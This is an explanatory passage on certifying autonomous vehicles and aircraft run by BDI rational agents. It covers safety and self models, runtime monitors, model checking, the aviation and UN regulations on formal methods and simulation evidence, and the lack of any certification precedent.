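The indoor robot shows how the safety model and the self model would work together. At one metre per second, it travels 0.7 metres between detecting an obstacle and starting to brake. If it detects a box two metres away, it must then stop within 1.3 metres of starting to brake. The safety model would contain this limit, and the self model would record the robot's actual braking distance. As the brakes wear, the agent could slow the robot down or call for maintenance before that distance reaches 1.3 metres.

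The 2018 paper's own example is an unmanned aircraft that must report its status to a ground station at least once a second. Its antenna is damaged, and the self model contains this rule:

```
antenna works  ⇔  aircraft can send  ∧  aircraft can receive
```

A runtime monitor infers that the aircraft cannot send and warns the agent that it is violating the reporting requirement. The agent may find that only receiving has failed and continue to report. It may find another way to communicate or, in the worst case, make an emergency landing.

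The monitor's conclusion does not follow from the rule. If the antenna does not work, the aircraft cannot both send and receive, but it may still be able to do one of them. The paper allows for this when the agent investigates further. Here the mistake causes only a false alarm, but it shows that the models need verification too. If a self model wrongly reported that a worn part was healthy, the system could leave its certified limits without detecting it.

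Fisher, Collins and colleagues suggest model checking the whole arrangement by letting any subsystem fail at any time and checking that the agent always responds safely. Engineers would write the monitors by hand at first, because safety documents are long and informal. The proposal describes an architecture and includes no trial on a working aircraft. Because it depends on an initial certificate, it could help keep an agent certified but not get it certified in the first place.

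### Official rules and the missing precedent

The official rules leave room for formal methods. The FAA issued its circular on DO-178C in July 2017, and *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) lists it as active. The equivalent European guidance, *AMC 20-115D* (2017) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), is not mandatory. An applicant may propose a different method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the particular product. The developers of a BDI agent could therefore propose their own combination of proofs and simulations. Britain still belonged to EASA in 2017, and the CAA kept the agency's existing guidance as its starting point when Britain left at the end of 2020.

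Simulation's status as evidence is less clear. DO-178C lets developers run some tests on a simulated version of the aircraft's computer if they account for the differences from the real one. Such a test simulates only the computer, so this does not settle how much a flight simulation that includes other aircraft and the weather should count.

The United Nations' rules for road vehicles are more explicit. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep to their lane automatically. Manufacturers may use simulation to support their safety case, but they must show that the simulator is valid for the relevant scenarios, including by comparing its results with physical tests. The regulation also requires track and road tests. VEC123's results would not meet a similar standard in aviation, because the team compared its checked model only with a flight simulator, not with a real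 aircraft.

In its 2011 guidance, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, also described a remote pilot as essential for any unmanned aircraft that flies near other civil aircraft. An Executive that supports a remote pilot fits this guidance better than one that replaces the pilot.

These documents date from 2011 to 2021, and none is a policy for rational agents. They do not establish how the CAA, EASA, the FAA or the UN would judge such an agent in late 2026, so a developer would need to check for newer rules on autonomy and the credibility of simulation.

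There is also no clear precedent. None of the published studies of VEC123, the vehicle platoon, the Mars rover and the van reports that a regulator certified the system. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that the autonomous systems they used as examples were unlikely to be certified at the time. A BDI-controlled vehicle may still have been certified, because this evidence comes from a few research papers, most of them several years old, and not from a search of regulators' records. A manufacturer could also have certified one without publishing how its software makes decisions.
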